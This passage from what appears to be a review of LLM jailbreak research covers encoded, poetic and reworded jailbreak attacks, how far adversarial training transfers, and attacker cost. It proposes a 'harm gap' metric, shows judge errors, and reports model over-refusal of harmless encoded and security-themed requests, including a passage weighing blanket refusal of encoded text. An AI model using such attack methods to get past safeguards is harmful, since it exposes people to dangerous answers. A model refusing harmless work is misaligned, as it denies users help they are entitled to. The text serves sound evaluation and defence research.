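| Du and colleagues | Requests with random strings | PAIR | 17% | 6% |
| Tamber and colleagues, rerankers | Simple edits | Inserted sentences | 21% | 23% |
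| Tamber and colleagues, rerankers | Paraphrases | Inserted sentences | 21% | 21% |
| Yoosuf and colleagues | Circuit breakers or latent adversarial training | Structured formats, eight attempts | – | 100% for most defences |
| Nasr and colleagues | Fixed sets of attacks | Adaptive attackers | – | 96% to 100% |

The largest improvements come from studies that trained on few or no realistic attack prompts. None of these studies trained a chatbot on encoded prompts and tested it on poetic ones, or the reverse, so they don't show how much training on one kind of transformation protects against another.

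### Is it worth raising the attacker's cost?

A defence may be useful even if it doesn't stop the most determined attacker. Many people who try a jailbreak probably copy a prompt from the internet and give up if it fails. Nasr and colleagues accept this for filters, which they say can still block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. But they don't consider a defence secure if breaking it takes only a moderate amount of computation, which an attacker can get by renting a cluster of processors for a day. Good encryption, by comparison, takes more computation to break than anyone has.

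Training can help considerably when attempts are limited. Suppose each attempt succeeds 40% of the time and the service closes an account after ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is $1 - 0.6^{10}$, or about 99%. If training lowers the per-attempt success rate to 4%, that chance falls to $1 - 0.96^{10}$, or about 34%. An attacker with a hundred accounts would still almost certainly succeed, but would have to do far more work and be easier to notice.

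Combined training raised the average number of rounds of simple edits needed to fool a reward model from 98 to 276, and 37% of the attacks had still failed after 512 rounds. Each round tried up to 256 versions of the text, so the average attack took up to about 25,000 versions before the training and up to about 71,000 after it. Someone running the model on their own computer could easily try that many, but a company would probably notice so many similar prompts from one customer.

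A defence can also make successful attacks easier to find afterwards. Of the 124 strings found by search that got past Snare's training, Du and colleagues could trace 109 because they contained enough trap tokens. This doesn't work for poems or rewordings, which are written without such a search and so needn't contain any trap tokens.

The extra time needed to find a jailbreak matters less if attackers can reuse it. If finding one takes $C$ hours and it then works for $n$ requests, each harmful answer takes $C/n$ hours on average. That average soon becomes small for a jailbreak that works for almost any request, especially once someone posts it online. Developers can keep $n$ small by finding new jailbreaks quickly and retraining a guard on them.

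How much it helps to make attacks harder also depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants thousands of fraudulent messages may give up if each one takes an hour of work, but someone who needs a single answer about a weapon can spend weeks on it, so the extra work may only delay them.

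## How can a robust model be told from one that refuses everything?

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so a robustness test also needs harmless prompts disguised the same way as the harmful ones.

### The harm gap

Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on four open models. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and 100 harmless requests on matching themes. Each model received every request in plain text, and again with Cyrillic look-alikes in place of many of the Latin letters, below a sentence announcing the encoding. The harm gap is

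$$\Delta = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{harmless}}$$

where $r$ is the share of requests that the model refuses. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, a gap of 0.82. With look-alike letters it refused 99% of both, so the gap was zero.

| Model | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Gap | Look-alikes: harmful | Look-alikes: harmless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
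| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 0.82 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 0.81 | 91% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 0.79 | 93% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 0.37 | 91% | 63% | 0.28 |

An attack benchmark would report only the harmful look-alike column, where the four models are within 8 percentage points of one another. Llama would score slightly better than Qwen, although Qwen still mostly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones and Llama didn't at all. Mistral would seem far safer with encoded requests than with plain ones. All four models could read the look-alike text, and they read the harmless requests about as well as the harmful ones, so differences in reading can't explain these gaps.

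The gap can also mislead if a study reports it without the two refusal rates. A model that refuses 94% of harmful requests and 48% of harmless ones has a gap of 0.46. A model that refuses 46% and 0%, respectively, has the same gap but answers more than half of the harmful requests.

### The wrapper or the characters?

Encoded prompts differ from plain ones in two ways, because the attack changes the characters and also adds a wrapper, the text that announces the encoding. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues put the same wrapper around requests in ordinary letters. In the table, the gap lost to the wrapper is the plain gap minus the gap in this third condition, and the rest of the loss comes from the characters. (The figures come from a separate run, so they differ slightly from those above.)

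| Model | Harmless refused: plain | Wrapper only | Look-alikes | Gap lost to wrapper | Gap lost to characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 83% | 99% | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 12% | 33% | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16% | 46% | 50% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 12% | 64% | −0.12 | 0.21 |

Llama refused 83% of harmless requests in readable English just because a sentence said they were encoded. This wrapper caused most of the over-refusal in Llama and Tülu 3, while look-alike letters caused most of it in Qwen. A developer who trained Llama on look-alike letters without harmless examples in the same wrapper might therefore miss the main cause of its over-refusal.

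The wrapper-only condition has its own weakness, because the wrapper falsely describes a plain sentence as encoded. A model may "decode" the sentence by repeating it, and the judge counted a bare repetition as a refusal. In this condition, 38% of Mistral's responses contained the text of the request, and the researchers couldn't tell repetition from ordinary quoting.

### What ordinary post-training changes

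The four models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what training does. Tülu 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its developers released a version from each stage of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO), and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

| | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: harmful refused | 100% | 96% | 96% |
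| Plain: harmless refused | 45% | 17% | 16% |
| Plain gap | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Look-alikes: harmful refused | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Look-alikes: harmless refused | 79% | 61% | 48% |
| Look-alike gap | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Shortfall | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The plain gap rose by 0.25, mostly because the model refused far fewer harmless requests, and the look-alike gap rose by 0.26. Training therefore helped about as much with the encoding as without it, but the look-alike gap ended about as far below the plain gap as it began. The shortfall widened by 0.15 to 0.50 after DPO, though that change is close to the smallest that 100 prompts of each kind can detect.

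Over the same stages, refusals of harmful look-alike prompts fell from 99% to 94%, a difference of five prompts, which could be chance. An attack benchmark would have shown no progress, or a slight decline, even though the model got much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The plain-text condition matters just as much. Before they had plain-text results, Zhang and colleagues saw refusals of encoded harmless prompts fall from stage to stage and concluded that training was gradually repairing the damage done by the encoding. They withdrew the claim after the plain-text results showed that refusals of harmless prompts were falling in general.

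All of these models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the main comparison uses one encoding. Of the seven encodings the researchers checked, only one other, an alphabet of bold mathematical letters, was usable on more than one model, and it gave different results. In bold letters, Llama refused 59% of the harmful requests and 41% of the harmless ones, a gap of 0.18 rather than the zero found in the main comparison. Qwen's gap was 0.77. Evidently, how much the gap shrinks depends on the combination of model and encoding. The checks also tended to discard encodings with larger gaps, so the complete loss of the gap seen in Llama may be less typical than the main result suggests.

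Evidence suggests that refusal rates mislead for much larger models too, at least for requests in plain English. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, sent 19 models 141 requests about protein design. The requests came in groups of three that set similar tasks for a harmless protein, a borderline one, and one from a dangerous organism or toxin. Seven models, including both Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6, refused all 15 clearly harmful control prompts in all five trials. Grok 4.20's refusal rate was 79 percentage points higher for requests about dangerous proteins than for those about harmless ones. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of all 141 requests, so its difference could be at most about 16 points. This difference isn't quite a harm gap, because some of the requests about dangerous proteins could come from legitimate researchers.

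### Errors in judging

A judge can count a response as a successful attack although it contains nothing useful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared automatic judges with people's ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, a keyword check for refusals overrated the attacks by 0.48 on average. Their own judge, which overrated them by only 0.01, uses the formula

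$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A vague or garbled answer therefore scores close to zero even if the model didn't refuse.

Such answers are common because jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which would have answered without them. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers in this one. GPT-4o also did worse on harmless exam questions when the more effective jailbreaks were applied to them.

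Keyword checks can greatly overstate the success of attacks that translate requests into rare languages. Nguyen and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 96.0% with a keyword check and 2.7% with a judge that followed the StrongREJECT instructions. When they read 50 of one model's final responses, 31 had only translated the request back into English.

Better judges now exist, but not everyone uses them. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on 330 responses that weren't outright refusals. About a third of the responses that JailbreakBench's judge counted as successes were failures according to human labels. The best judge, JADES, breaks each request into smaller questions and wrongly counted only 3.9% of failed attacks as successes. But *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) counts every response that isn't a refusal as a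 successful jailbreak.

The opposite error is to count repeated text as a refusal. Zhang and colleagues gave their refusal judge 1,500 pieces of encoded text with no answer attached, and it labelled every one a refusal. The judge was following its instructions, which told it to treat mere repetition as refusal, so the fault lay in the definition. This hardly affected the gaps for look-alike letters, but it mattered for text with invisible characters between the letters. There, the final Tülu 3 model's gap was 0.46 as first reported, 0.69 without the responses that repeated the prompt, and 0.17 if all of those counted as refusals. The researchers therefore didn't rely on that encoding.

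"Refusal" in their results also covers more than declining to answer. When two other language models checked a sample, they labelled about half to two-thirds of the responses the judge had counted as refusals as repetition or irrelevant text. A model that responds this way to harmless requests still fails its users, but this may be due as much to confusion as to caution.

A model can also seem safe because it can't read the prompt, as the decode-then-comply formula predicts. Mistral decoded none of the text in bold mathematical letters, and the judge recorded a refusal for every request, harmful or harmless. A test with only harmful prompts would have ranked Mistral as the safest of the four models on this encoding.

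Judges built to detect harm don't help measure over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a guard model correctly labels the refusal of a harmless request as safe, so the label doesn't show that the refusal was a mistake.

### Tests of over-refusal

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with harmless requests that look dangerous. *XSTest* (2023) uses hand-written prompts of this kind and attributes over-refusal to models reacting too strongly to particular words. One version of Llama 2 wouldn't explain how to "blow up a balloon". *OR-Bench* (2024) automatically generates many more such prompts. It counts a refusal as over-refusal if a safe and plausible answer is possible. Weidener and colleagues report that XSTest has 250 safe prompts and OR-Bench has 80,000, and that in tests of 32 models on OR-Bench, safer models generally refused more harmless requests.

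Current models do well on the older tests, but these tests are still useful for checking a new defence. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six commercial models on several public test collections and found the classic ones close to saturated. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences under which a model refused less than 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding questions. On XSTest, the same defences raised the model's refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points.

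A test using harmless prompts with alarming words can still miss excessive refusals if the prompts cover too few topics. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested models trained with SecAlign, a defence against instructions hidden in documents. They refused 3% to 7% of general harmless texts that contained words such as "ignore" or "override", but 45% to 65% of harmless texts about computer security with the same words. SecAlign's training had included harmless security documents to prevent false alarms. Models trained with another defence, StruQ, refused about 70% of both kinds. The whole test had only 61 samples, so the exact rates are uncertain.

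Neither XSTest nor OR-Bench contains encoded text. Zhang and colleagues read 11 studies of attacks that transform the prompt, and found only one that measured how often models refuse harmless requests in the same form. In that study, Handa and colleagues rewrote their 50 harmful requests to make them harmless while keeping the alarming words, then encoded them with five ciphers. According to Zhang and colleagues, the highest refusal rate for these harmless requests was 40%, for gpt-oss-20b with a cipher that replaces letters with positions in a grid. In an earlier version of the study, which tested only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash in this way, the highest rate was 16%, for Gemini with word substitution. Gemini could hardly read the other four ciphers, so its lower rates on those are weak evidence of its judgement.

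Testing a defence on harmless prompts that don't share the form of the attacks can make it look more precise than it is. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a detector that responded to all the jailbroken harmful prompts and to none of 100 harmless ones. But the harmless prompts were apparently not written as jailbreaks, so the detector may have recognised only the form. *SelfGuard* (2026) tests a detector for prompts with text and images more carefully, using three sets of 218 harmless inputs, one of which has manipulated formats. The detector had more trouble with harmless inputs that used alarming words, flagging 18% of them.

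### Is it acceptable to refuse all encoded text?

Zhang and colleagues take no position on this question. The case for refusing is that few people have an honest reason to write to a chatbot in Cyrillic look-alikes, and those who do can usually resend the request in plain text. A refusal delays them by a few seconds, while answering a harmful request could do serious damage. A guard model can also reasonably block text it can't read. Anthropic accepted this trade-off when it made its classifiers flag any attempt to teach the model a new cipher.

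However, some encodings have ordinary uses. Programmers often use Base64, and leetspeak is common in online games. A programmer who asks why some Base64 won't decode can't send it as plain text instead. Blanket refusal also works only on text that the model identifies as encoded, so it may fail against a new code. It seems defensible for rare encodings in a service where a single harmful answer would do serious damage, but much less so for Base64 in a coding assistant. In either case, a developer who chooses blanket refusal should describe it as a rule about the form of a prompt, not as evidence that the model can detect harm.

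This argument doesn't extend to poems. People ask chatbots to explain poems, improve them and reply in verse, and someone who wants help with a sonnet can't resend it as prose, because the verse is what they want help with. The argument makes no sense for semantic rewrites, because any ordinary request is a rewording of some other one. For example, a model that refused every question in the past tense couldn't answer ordinary questions about history.

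### Harmless verse and rewrites

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often models refuse harmless poems. Bisconti and colleagues compared prose and verse only for harmful requests, so the low attack success rates they found for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could mean either that these models recognised the harmful intent despite the verse or that they tend to refuse requests in verse generally. The second explanation is possible because Sorokoletova and colleagues found that verse is very easy to detect in a model's internal activity. They recommend defences that connect recognising the form with recognising the intent. Training a model only on harmful poems could easily teach it to refuse requests just because they are poems.

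For reworded prompts, Jiang and colleagues measured refusals of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, and *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* measured false alarms on informal wording. The past-tense experiments are less informative because their harmless requests weren't in the past tense, so refusals reflected general caution more than a reaction to the tense.

The missing test for verse would be easy to run. A language model could rewrite matched harmful and harmless requests as poems, using the same instruction for both, and people could check that each harmless poem still contains the original request. The judge would need a separate category for responses that miss the request, because a model might respond to a poem requesting a bread recipe by praising its imagery, which is neither refusing nor complying.

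### The minimum a study should report

A study of whether robustness transfers should send harmful requests and matched harmless ones under at least four conditions:

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Plain text | Gives the baseline for both refusal rates |
| The attack's wrapper around plain text | Separates the effect of the wrapper from that of the transformation |
| A trained transformation, with new requests | Shows whether the training worked |
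| An untrained transformation | Shows whether the robustness transferred |

Verse usually has no wrapper, so prose of the same length would be a better control for it. If the trained and untrained transformations use different wrappers, each wrapper needs its own control. The study should run every condition on the model before training, on a copy trained only on plain requests, and on a copy trained on the transformed prompts. Running four conditions on these three versions of the model, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, would produce 2,400 responses, far fewer than the roughly 60,000 in the main poetry experiment.

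The researchers should ask each model to restate the transformed harmless requests, to test whether it can read them. The judge should distinguish between refusals, repeated or irrelevant text, useless answers and useful answers. People should check a sample from every condition, including the harmless prompts.

With $n$ requests of each kind, the margin of error for a harm gap is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r_{\text{harmful}}(1-r_{\text{harmful}}) + r_{\text{harmless}}(1-r_{\text{harmless}})}{n}}$$

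For Qwen's gap of 0.61 with look-alike letters, this gives a margin of 0.11. The margin for the difference between two such gaps is about 0.15, so detecting a difference of 0.10 between two training sets requires at least 225 requests of each kind. Fewer are enough if both models get the same requests and their responses are compared one by one.
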